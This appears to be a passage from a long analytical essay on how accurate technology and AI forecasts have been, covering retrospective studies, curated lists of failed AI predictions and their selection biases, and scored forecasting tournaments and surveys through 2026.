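Forecasts did much worse in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013). The paper counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 percent of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of the longer ones did.

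One of Fye's co-authors later applied the 30 percent rule to long-term forecasts on a wider range of subjects. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including reports by the United Nations, NASA and the Club of Rome. The researchers could determine the outcomes of 435 and dropped 12 extreme cases. Of the remaining 423 forecasts, 152 (36 percent) succeeded. Trend extrapolations from data succeeded most often, at 49 percent, while forecasts that came from asking experts succeeded 17 percent of the time.

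Karnofsky commissioned a different kind of sample from Arb Research, a small firm. He wanted authors who had thought about the future but had not become famous for being right about it, so he chose the science fiction writers Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb scored the predictions in about a third of their non-fiction.

| Study | Forecasts | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, from 1967 for 2000 | About 45% |
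| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, from the 1990s for 2020 | 76% (average score) |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, up to 10 years ahead | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, more than 10 years ahead | 14% |
| Mullins | 423 on many subjects, 10 years or more ahead | 36% |
| Karnofsky | Asimov, 30 years or more ahead | 44% |
| Karnofsky | Clarke, 30 years or more ahead | 47% |
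| Karnofsky | Heinlein, 30 years or more ahead | 32% |

These percentages don't measure the same thing, so averaging them would be a mistake. The most puzzling gap is between 14 percent in Fye's study and 36 percent in Mullins's, because both used the same rule. Mullins's set covered a wider range of subjects, but that doesn't explain the gap, since its technology forecasts did slightly better than the rest, at 37 percent. The most obvious remaining difference is that Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that paid for Mullins's study, picked the documents for it partly for their analytical rigour.

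Mullins also found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded as often as those for ten. How far ahead a forecast looks could still make a difference, because the 30 percent rule allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A ten-year forecast can be three years out and still succeed, while a thirty-year forecast can be nine years out.

### Which way the errors run

In most of these sets, the usual mistake was to expect something that did not happen, the opposite of the mistake that the anthologies collect. According to Bell Labs' summary of Albright's study, more than half of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener forecast did not occur in the twentieth century. In Mullins's data, 187 of the 271 failed forecasts concerned events that had still not happened when the researchers checked, and the other 84 concerned events that happened at the wrong time. Of 58 forecasts by expert panels,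 nearly all from a study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, ten succeeded, nine were mistimed and 39 had not come true at all.

A compiler who wanted to show that experts promise too much could therefore get about fifty entries from five pages of one book. Those entries would be good evidence against the view that experts err only by underestimating technology. They would not show that over-optimism is the more common error, because the form of a list largely determines which errors it can contain. A forecast that something will happen by 2000 can fail if it arrives late, early or never, but it can't be a wrongful dismissal. Kahn and Wiener set out to list likely innovations, so their list excludes wrongful dismissals, just as *The Experts Speak* excludes correct dismissals.

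For events that did happen, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts gave too late a date about as often as too early a one, and Mullins found the same overall. But of the events forecast by expert panels, the 19 that happened came about six years earlier, on average, than the panels had predicted. At first sight, this could support Yudkowsky's claim that technologies seem further away than they are.

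Survivorship bias is a better explanation, because the average leaves out the 39 events that had not happened, many of them already decades overdue. If one event happens five years early and another, forecast for 1985, happens in 2045, the average includes only the early one until 2045. The panel therefore looks too pessimistic until the late event is counted, when it looks much too optimistic.

### The missing denials

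These sets contain hardly any impossibility claims, so none of them gives an error rate for such claims. Mullins reports that the data contained no negative forecasts, meaning forecasts that an event would not occur before a certain time. The source documents did contain at least one, a 1983 forecast that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a significant number of farms by 2000. It may have been among the many forecasts that the researchers could not check.

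Kott and Perconti's list includes a few forecasts that a technology would not arrive, such as one that laser weapons would not be available on ground or air platforms, but too few to estimate how often such forecasts are wrong. They also describe a more serious gap, which is that they did not look for technologies that had appeared by 2020 but that none of their sources had predicted. They think these failures matter just as much to an army. Counting them would still not show how many negative forecasts were wrong, because an author who doesn't mention a technology has not called it impossible.

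One small study, described by Kott and Perconti, included both positive and negative forecasts. In 1981, a group predicted that nine possible developments in mental health care would occur and that nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. The total doesn't show how many of the five errors were negative forecasts.

Tetlock's work provides a much larger set of forecasts in which forecasters could answer no. The experts in his study of political judgement mostly forecast events up to five years ahead, but he also put some longer-range questions to small groups in 1988 and 1997. He once wrote that there was no evidence anyone could forecast politics ten years ahead beyond "the excruciatingly obvious". He could check this when the last of the 25-year questions came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in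 World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

In 1988, 13 people judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and 34 people did the same in 1997. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. They answered on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The table leaves out answers of exactly 0.5.

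| Subject and forecasters | Rated below 50%, but happened | Rated above 50%, but did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 18 of 792 (2%) | 15 of 66 (23%) |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 65 of 1,711 (4%) | 37 of 83 (45%) |
| Borders, specialists | 96 of 1,066 (9%) | 18 of 74 (24%) |
| Borders, others | 214 of 2,238 (10%) | 41 of 151 (27%) |

The forecasters were wrong 393 times when they thought a change unlikely and 111 times when they thought one likely. But they rated changes as unlikely far more often, and those judgements failed only 7 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent when they rated a change as likely. Someone who collected only the errors would find more than three times as many missed changes as false alarms and, without knowing these rates, might conclude that experts cannot foresee change.

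The zeros are more relevant, since a rating of 40 percent is hardly a denial. They made up 65 percent of all answers, partly because Tetlock had told people to round down if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10 percent. Tetlock and colleagues do not say how often the zeros failed, but a rough upper limit can be calculated from their calibration scores. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, and it was 0.002 or 0.003 for every group. If the zeros failed at a rate of *x*, they alone added 0.65*x*² to the score, so *x* can't have been much above 7 percent.

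Even that ceiling is weak evidence about denials in general. All 393 missed changes concern the same dozen events, such as North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, so they are far from independent. Saying no was also safe, since someone who ruled out every change would have been wrong on only 12 percent of the 25-year nuclear questions and 23 percent of those about borders. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that this makes the results unrepresentative.

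Within those limits, the nuclear specialists beat the other forecasters, but the specialists on borders did no better than anyone else. A companion analysis, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), found that the nuclear specialists kept their advantage whatever probability a decision-maker chose as the threshold for acting. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while political science has no comparable account of why borders move. If they are right, denials by physicists and engineers may be more reliable than denials about politics, but two subjects are not enough to test the idea.

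### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy and was disappointed by how little he could learn from it. He explains why in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), and his reasons apply to nearly every old set of forecasts.

Many forecasts are too vague to score. The RAND study of 1964 predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988 but did not specify how accurate they had to be. It also predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000. That could mean one vaccine against everything, which does not exist, or vaccines against many separate diseases, which already existed in 1964. The study also predicted a light rocket weapon that a soldier could carry by 1984, which seems to describe the bazooka of 1942. Mullins's researchers thought they must have misunderstood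 that forecast.

A precise forecast can still be impossible to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the researchers found two sources that disagreed, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. They could determine whether the forecast was right for 57 percent of the forecasts that were clear enough to assess. If wrong forecasts are harder to check than right ones, perhaps because nobody keeps statistics on things that never happened, the 36 percent success rate is too high.

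Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities. Being right half the time is excellent calibration for someone who claimed to be 50 percent sure but poor for someone who claimed 90. To judge calibration, researchers have to translate the forecasters' words into numbers, and their choices can change the result. Mullins's rules count "likely" as a prediction that something will happen, leave out "may" and "could", and treat any probability of 40 percent or less as a prediction that it won't. Under these rules, Fermi's ten percent would have counted as a wrong prediction that the event wouldn't happen.

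The lack of a baseline matters most for comparing forecasters, because anyone can be right often by predicting easy things. Several of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy, such as that there would be no time travel. Arb also rated how difficult each prediction had been at the time. Heinlein was right on 1 of his 17 hard predictions, and Clarke on 14 of 24, but the difficulty ratings are guesses made with hindsight. A 1967 poll of ordinary educated people about Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations would have been a much better baseline, but nobody took one.

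Mullins calculated, as a baseline, that a random guess would succeed 21 percent of the time. Muehlhauser does not find this convincing, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The calculation assumes that the event is certain to happen within a 59-year period, so a guess can be wrong only about the date. Mullins also concludes that all seven forecasting methods did better than guessing, although two of them, including expert panels, scored below 21 percent. He tested for evidence that a method was worse than guessing, but finding none does not show that the method was better.

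Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little reason to try hard, since hardly anyone planned to check their forecasts. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies later scored the forecasts in them.

Closed sets also have selection effects, though milder ones than an anthology's. Libraries keep reports by NASA and the United Nations, while companies usually throw away their private forecasts. Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's documents, and Kott and Perconti passed over works that were vague or gave no date. People who write books about the future are also likely to be more excited about it than colleagues who don't. None of these filters depends directly on whether the forecasts came true, so the sets are usable, but their success rates describe published enthusiasts better than they describe experts as a group.

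### A study of impossibility claims

A proper error rate for denials would need a study designed to collect them, but most of the methods already exist. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched two databases on a single day for *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, their review of research on extrapolating trends. They published their exact search terms and cut 5,498 results to 25 studies by stated rules, so anyone who doubts the selection can repeat it. The same approach would work for collecting denials from old journals.

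1. Choose the sources by title and date alone, for example every tenth issue of *Nature*, *Scientific American* and an engineering weekly from 1900 to 1960.
2. Publish the definitions, the test of expertise and the scoring rule before anyone opens an issue.
3. Have two people read each issue separately and copy out every impossibility claim, with its qualifications.
4. Have other people record the ground of each claim and its deadline, without knowing what happened.
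5. Have a third group find out what happened and apply the scoring rule.

The readers in the third step should not rely on searching for words such as "impossible" and "never". An expert can dismiss an idea as "a pretty toy" or say that it will interest our great-grandchildren, and a search would miss both.

The coders in the fourth step should not know the outcome, because a coder who knows that a denial failed may be tempted to classify it as a failure of imagination instead of an appeal to physical law. This is the hardest part to arrange, since everybody knows that aeroplanes fly. One solution is to remove the name of the invention, so that the coder reads only that "the machine" would be too heavy for any available engine. Some coders will still recognise it, so the researchers could ask each coder to guess whether the claim proved right, and distrust the coding wherever the guesses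 are much better than chance.

Kott and Perconti's requirement of a complete and tested system is a better scoring standard than commercial success, which depends on prices and wars as well as on what is possible. A claim with a deadline is wrong if the system existed by then. For claims without a deadline, it is fairest to report the share that had failed after 25, 50 and 75 years, counting those that have held so far in the total. The results should also appear both per statement and per question.

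The same issues would contain proposals that no expert dismissed, and the researchers should follow up a random sample of those too. They could then estimate the cell marked "unknown" in the fourfold table and tell whether the ideas that experts dismissed did worse than the ones they did not dismiss.

The study would have to be large to distinguish an error rate of 1 percent from one of 3 percent. With 100 separate questions, the researchers should expect one failure at the lower rate and three at the higher, and chance could easily hide the difference. With 300, they should expect three or nine, and if they took six or more as a sign of the higher rate, they would still be wrong about one time in ten. With 1,000, they should expect 10 or 30, and would be unlikely to confuse the two rates. Arb found and scored several hundred predictions in about eight weeks, so the work is feasible. If three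 journals don't contain enough separate questions, the researchers should add more journals by the same rule rather than fill the gap with famous cases.

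## Judging lists of failed AI predictions

Sceptics about AI keep lists of predicted advances that didn't arrive on time, and optimists keep lists of things that people wrongly said no machine would ever do. Every entry on these lists could be accurate. Readers now have a better way to check them than memory, because hundreds of people recently answered the same questions about what AI would do by specific dates, before anyone knew the outcomes.

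### Lists on both sides

Patrick Grady's website The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) opens with Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, who wrote in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39. In 1965 Simon gave machines twenty years to become capable of any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, thought a generation would be enough to solve most of the problem of artificial intelligence. By July 2026 The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions had 37 records. Grady gives its purpose as "neither ridicule nor vindication", although the site's web address is a joke about the boy who cried wolf. (In the fable, the wolf does come in the end.)

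The early optimism was real. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a 1957 talk in which Simon said the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He made the chess prediction in the same talk, along with three others: within ten years, computers would prove an important new theorem, computers would write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. The psychology prediction came closest to being right, and compilers seldom quote it.

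AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs the "loudest" public predictions about AI and grades each one against dated evidence. By September 4, 2026, it had logged 11 predictions and settled five, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that deep learning would soon outdo radiologists, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

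Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) has 23 entries, one per person. Nearly all of these people expected AI too early, but the list includes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as a counterexample who expected too little. When Keenable counted every statement instead of one per person, there were 44 statements by 30 people.

Sceptics' errors are harder to find in one place, but Dan Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* reviews the errors of the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22 percent in 2025. He thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company should have fired its chief executive. Gemini reached 750 million. He also said repeatedly in 2024 and 2025 that language models could not get much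 better, but they did.

*The future history of AI* (Perlin) gives a shorter list of things that "everybody knew" AI would never do, including chess, Go, ping-pong and turning speech into text. Perlin doesn't say who made these predictions or when, so they can't be checked. The chess entry is particularly doubtful, since Simon and Newell predicted in the 1950s that a computer would become chess champion. Another list includes chess for the opposite reason, that experts expected success too soon.

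### What could have got in

Each of these lists has a different selection rule, and the rules account for much of what a reader sees.

| List | Errors it mostly contains | Could a correct forecast get in? | Could an undated "never" get in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions | Expecting AI too early | No | No |
| AI Forecast Ledger | Expecting AI too early | Yes | No |
| Keenable | Expecting AI too early | No | No |
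| Luu | Expecting too little of AI | Yes | Yes, once events refute it |
| Perlin | Expecting too little of AI | No | Yes, once events refute it |

Grady's site labels each forecast either "falsified" or "open". It lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 case for superhuman AI by 2033 as open, and has no label to give it if it comes true. All of the site's settled predictions will therefore be failures, however accurate forecasters are.

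The Ledger is better because its compilers record hits as well as misses. But five forecasts with one hit are too few to show much about how often AI forecasts succeed. Even if they were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent. The five are also the loudest forecasts, and loudness is a poor way to choose experts. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks the surest way to build a following is to take strong positions that leave no room for doubt. Sceptics are also chosen for loudness. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* criticises the media for interviewing Zitron when more careful and accurate critics of AI are available.

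Keenable's rule is the most carefully stated, and it shows how a neutral-looking test can determine whether a list mostly contains predictions that overestimated AI or ones that underestimated it. An entry needs a notable person, a falsifiable claim and a deadline that had passed by August 28, 2026. A 2010 prediction that AI would do a task by 2020 qualifies if AI hadn't done it by the end of 2020. A 2010 prediction that AI would not do the task before 2060 is wrong as soon as a machine does it, but the rule excludes it because 2060 is still decades away. The rule also excludes predictions that AI would never do the task, because they have no deadline.

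Luu was replying to a list of Zitron's failed predictions on a Reddit forum for people who want AI to advance faster. He suspected the list might be biased, so he asked ChatGPT for Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, and read the posts behind them. He found that at least one entry on the Reddit list was unfair. Zitron was listed as predicting that OpenAI would collapse within one to two years, but he had written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money.

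Luu then left that prediction out of his scoring, because a company that spends more than it earns must do one or the other. This is reasonable, but stricter rules about which predictions count make a record look worse, because leaving out easy successes raises the failure rate.

### Grading the entries

There are also problems with how the compilers graded several entries. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would "do better" than them within five years. Both Grady and the Ledger's compilers mark him wrong because the number of radiologists in the United States grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That growth shows his advice was bad, but not whether his forecast that software would read scans better than radiologists by 2021 was wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, also presented the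 forecast as a failure at the start of *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022).

Other entries on Grady's site add a deadline or a certainty that the speaker did not express. Andrew Ng said AI could "probably" automate any mental task that takes under a second, "either now or in the near future", and Grady set the deadline at 2021. Keenable's compilers point out that Mark Zuckerberg was describing a company goal. The statistician I. J. Good said only that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century, and even perfectly calibrated predictions made with that confidence are wrong nearly half the time. Minsky later denied making the best-known forecast attributed to him, that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years of 1970.

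The Ledger's one hit, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, has the opposite flaw. The Ledger credits Yudkowsky, who had bet on it against the AI researcher Paul Christiano. According to Christiano's 2022 account of the bet, Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16 percent or more and Christiano had put it below 8 percent. Yudkowsky was closer, but both thought it unlikely, so his forecast does not really count as a successful prediction if Fermi's ten percent does not count as a failed one.

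Forecasters tend to score well when they grade their own predictions. Luu reports that Kurzweil is famous for 86 percent accuracy, but Luu checked the same predictions and scored them at 7 percent. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, Marcus reviewed his own "Hitting a Wall" essay and found it "bang on" in most respects.

There is also a nearly complete record of Marcus's claims. davegoldblatt (2026), in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, extracted 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts Marcus had published since May 2022. Of the claims that evidence could settle by March 2026, more were right than wrong, and he did best on specific technical criticisms.

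This is a much better method than collecting glaring errors, but language models gave all the verdicts and no human verified them. In a discussion on frontpage, a site that mirrors the forum Hacker News, davegoldblatt admitted having no clean answer to the objection that language models were judging claims about language models. Commenters also complained that Marcus makes many safe claims, such as that chatbots make mistakes, and a few sweeping ones about a coming crash. Repeating the safe claims would raise his score without showing whether he is right about the crash.

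The records of Zitron and Marcus show that how accurate AI sceptics seem depends heavily on which sceptic one picks. Sceptics would seem nearly always wrong to a reader who knew only Luu's article, but usually right to one who knew only the Marcus dataset.

### What AI records leave out

Even researchers who collect AI forecasts without trying to embarrass anyone end up with too many early dates. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains why, and its best example is a bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a computer would have passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, and Kapor bet that none would. The MIRI dataset, the collection of public predictions used earlier to compare groups of researchers, recorded a prediction for Kurzweil but none for Kapor.

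Kapor's side of the bet is a reverse prediction, meaning a prediction that something will *not* have happened by a date. If a list omits these, its forecasts can depend almost entirely on the question people were asked rather than on what they think. For example, the MIRI dataset had several estimates of 70 years from a group who seem to have been asked whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers had kept the "within 70 years" answers and dropped the others.

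Suppose 100 researchers are asked about human-level AI. Thirty expect it within 30 years, another 30 expect it between 30 and 70 years from now, and 40 expect it later or never. If the question is "Will it come within 30 years?", a careless compiler records 30 predictions of 30 years. If the question is "Will it come within 70 years?", the same compiler records 60 predictions of 70 years, even though the researchers' opinions are identical.

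Careful recording can fix that error, but some reverse predictions are never written down. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only the five who expect it before 2050 will write about it. If each writer's date is the middle of the decade, the average date in those five books is 2025, while the average for all ten writers is 2050.

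People who expect AI soon also have more reason to speak up. They are more worried or excited about it, and publishers find their books more interesting. Unusual opinions are more likely to get into print, which favours very late dates as well as very early ones. The optimism of people who choose to work on AI adds to the bias toward early dates.

AI Impacts tried to measure the combined effect by comparing public statements with surveys. Surveys should be less affected because people mostly agree to take part before seeing the questions, usually answer anonymously, and don't need a striking opinion to be included. The median predicted date was less than a decade later in surveys than in public statements. Publication bias of that size can't account for Simon's error of more than forty years.

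A list of failed predictions leaves out many correct forecasts. For every dated failure on Grady's site, the opposite prediction came true. Anyone who said in 1965 that machines would not be able to do all human work by 1985 was right, but nobody has collected those correct predictions on a website.

### Two verdicts on the same year

Forecasts about 2025 show how far apart volunteered and solicited predictions can be. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor evaluated a dozen predictions that people had volunteered, mostly online. Ten were wrong or probably wrong, and nine of those ten overestimated AI progress. The only fully correct one was Marcus's prediction that, by the end of 2025, no single system would manage more than four of a set of tasks he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on.

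Taylor calls this a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Todd compared panels of forecasters who had all answered the same questions. He reached the opposite conclusion about a period that included most of 2025, finding that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred.

Both can be right, partly because hit-or-miss grading ignores the size of an error. One of Taylor's entries is an engineer's forecast of a 60 percent chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. No AI solved one that year, so the entry is marked false. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers that Todd cites, the median date for a result of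 this kind was about 2054. Measured against the date of the announcement, the engineer was off by nine months and the researchers by about 28 years, but only the engineer's forecast would appear on a list of missed deadlines.

### Forecasts fixed in advance

The largest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate and pandemics, and they earned rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes.

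According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
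| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advance in language models lay behind all four surprises, so they are not independent failures. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, but the chance could have been as high as 2.3 percent if the four could only happen together.

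The experts had an advantage on AI, but across all 38 questions in the tournament they and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Both groups were much too optimistic about climate technology, so they did not simply underestimate all technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

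Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which such rules are hard to beat. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey of predictions for 2025. Participants who expected rapid AI progress made more accurate predictions about AI. The 421 participants came mainly through the newsletter and social media posts of the organisation AI Digest. Half of them expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

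| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
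| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast was around 30 percent below the final result before the announcement and around 10 percent too high after it, so the two errors largely cancelled out.

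Participants could also give ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Over all seven questions, about 77 percent of the ranges contained it, which is good calibration on average, but for revenue only 58 percent did. Seven questions are too few to show that the group is well calibrated in general.

Some forecasters who pick their own questions have much longer records. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions graded by 2026, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partly right ones.

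The writers try to predict unusual events, so 48 percent is better than it sounds. Most of their misses came from expecting the right thing too soon. In 2023, for example, they predicted that within a year somebody would spend more than a billion dollars training a single model, but it took a little longer. But one of their worst recent misses was a sceptical prediction that investment in humanoid robots would fade. In an analysis of the forecasts up to 2024, they scored 75 percent on what companies would do and 38 percent on geopolitics and investment.

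In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might become superintelligent within a few years. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast events had moved compared with the scenario. For example, if an event predicted to take ten months took fifteen, progress was at two thirds of the predicted pace.

Overall they put the pace at about 65 percent. The figure depends on how they average, because seven of their 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75 percent. They prefer the 65 percent figure, which averages over categories, because they think computing power is a poor guide to what AI can do. According to Todd, the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent by October 2026.

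OpenAI's revenue was ahead of the scenario even in 2025, at about $20 billion compared with a predicted $18 billion. Software skills were behind it. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would reach 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. Epoch AI's participants also overestimated scores on that test, so even people with good records on AI can err in different directions on different questions.

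Todd's comparison covers roughly the 18 months to October 2026 and draws on the panel that Murphy and colleagues recruited, in which he was a forecaster. He predicted that AI would score 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average for experts and superforecasters, but AI reached 53 percent a year before that date. Most of the panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a person three hours, but it reached that level by April.

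He ranks superforecasters and the public as the most mistaken, with AI experts closer but still expecting slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months. That fits *AI 2027* fairly well, since at 65 percent of the predicted pace, six months of predicted progress takes about nine months.

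### Who chose the questions and the dates

None of these sets is a random sample of questions about AI. The tournament's organisers wanted to study threats to humanity, and they closed the forecasts in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was an especially bad time to expect steady progress. Epoch AI's questions were meant to track whether AI was on course to automate AI research, so five of the 11 were about tests of skills needed for that research. The State of AI Report and the AI Futures Project each chose and graded their own predictions.

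The time of scoring matters as much as the period, because scoring before the deadline finds forecasts that were too slow before it finds those that were too fast. When Todd wrote in October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not too high. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and the companies had passed that in July. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies was $225 billion. He suspects that is too high, but he could not yet count it as a miss.

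The Olympiad question has a similar problem. It asked for the year in which AI would win gold, so it could close in 2025 only if AI won. Had AI failed, the question would still be open and the forecasters' caution would not have counted in their favor. Removing the question raises the average probability for the other three outcomes to 12 percent for superforecasters and 30 percent for experts, which is still low. Todd's main finding also holds without it, because several of the panel's forecasts were already too low by the end of 2025.

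For the next year or two, it makes sense to expect faster progress on AI benchmarks than a typical superforecaster does, and somewhat slower progress than the head of an AI company does. The same correction shouldn't be applied to every forecast. Forecasters overestimated public concern about AI and the score on SWE-Bench, while Todd and most others correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

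Todd also gives two reasons for his errors that other forecasters can learn from. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that on many tests a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

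### Forecasts for decades ahead

The tournament was partly designed to test whether forecasters' short-run accuracy is related to their long-range forecasts. Forecasters who were more accurate on the 38 questions did not hold consistently different views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. The results therefore don't support inferring that people who underestimated AI in 2025 must also be wrong about 2050. Short-run accuracy may still matter, since 38 questions on mixed subjects measure skill only roughly, but nobody can yet use it to pick the right long-range forecasters.

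Epoch AI's survey supports the same conclusion. Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the 2025 benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later, who did very slightly better. Epoch AI explains that a person can expect later dates without expecting slower benchmark progress. Some researchers think AI will pass the tests quickly and still take decades to do most jobs, because the tests leave out much of what makes the jobs hard. These researchers predicted rapid progress on benchmarks, so it does not count against them.

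The missed date for a Millennium problem is more damaging to long-range forecasts, because it was itself a long-range forecast. But the same effect as in Todd's comparison applies here. Forecasts made in 2024 for the 2050s can already have failed only if they were too late. A forecast that was too early, such as one that placed a milestone in 2054 when it will not come until 2100, will not be proved wrong until 2054. A fair test would add up the probabilities that researchers gave to each milestone in the survey arriving by 2026, and compare the total with the number that arrived.

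Older forecasts are also a reason not to shift every long-range date earlier. A reader who had noticed in 1960 that some people underestimated computers, and had therefore trusted Simon on the next twenty years, would have been badly wrong. The founders of AI expected progress decades too early, while researchers in 2024 expected it decades too late, at least in mathematics. The tournament's questions for 2030 will provide more evidence. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists, and experts gave 9 percent.

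### Saying that AI can never do something

The scored sets are even less informative about claims that AI can never do something, because they contain no such claims. Their questions are about a score, a sum of money or an event by a date. People also tend to build benchmarks from tasks that a computer can grade, so fast progress on them is weak evidence about work that is hard to grade. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench has clean problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

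Some supposedly failed predictions that AI would never do something were only reports that it couldn't do it yet. In 2022, Scott Alexander argued in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (Astral Codex Ten) that an image generator's flaws would soon disappear. His evidence was that later versions of GPT had fixed most of the flaws on Gary Marcus's earlier lists. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that GPT had improved on those examples but disputed what that showed. The lists are good evidence that particular flaws tend not to last, but they show a failed prediction only where Marcus had said that the flaw would remain.

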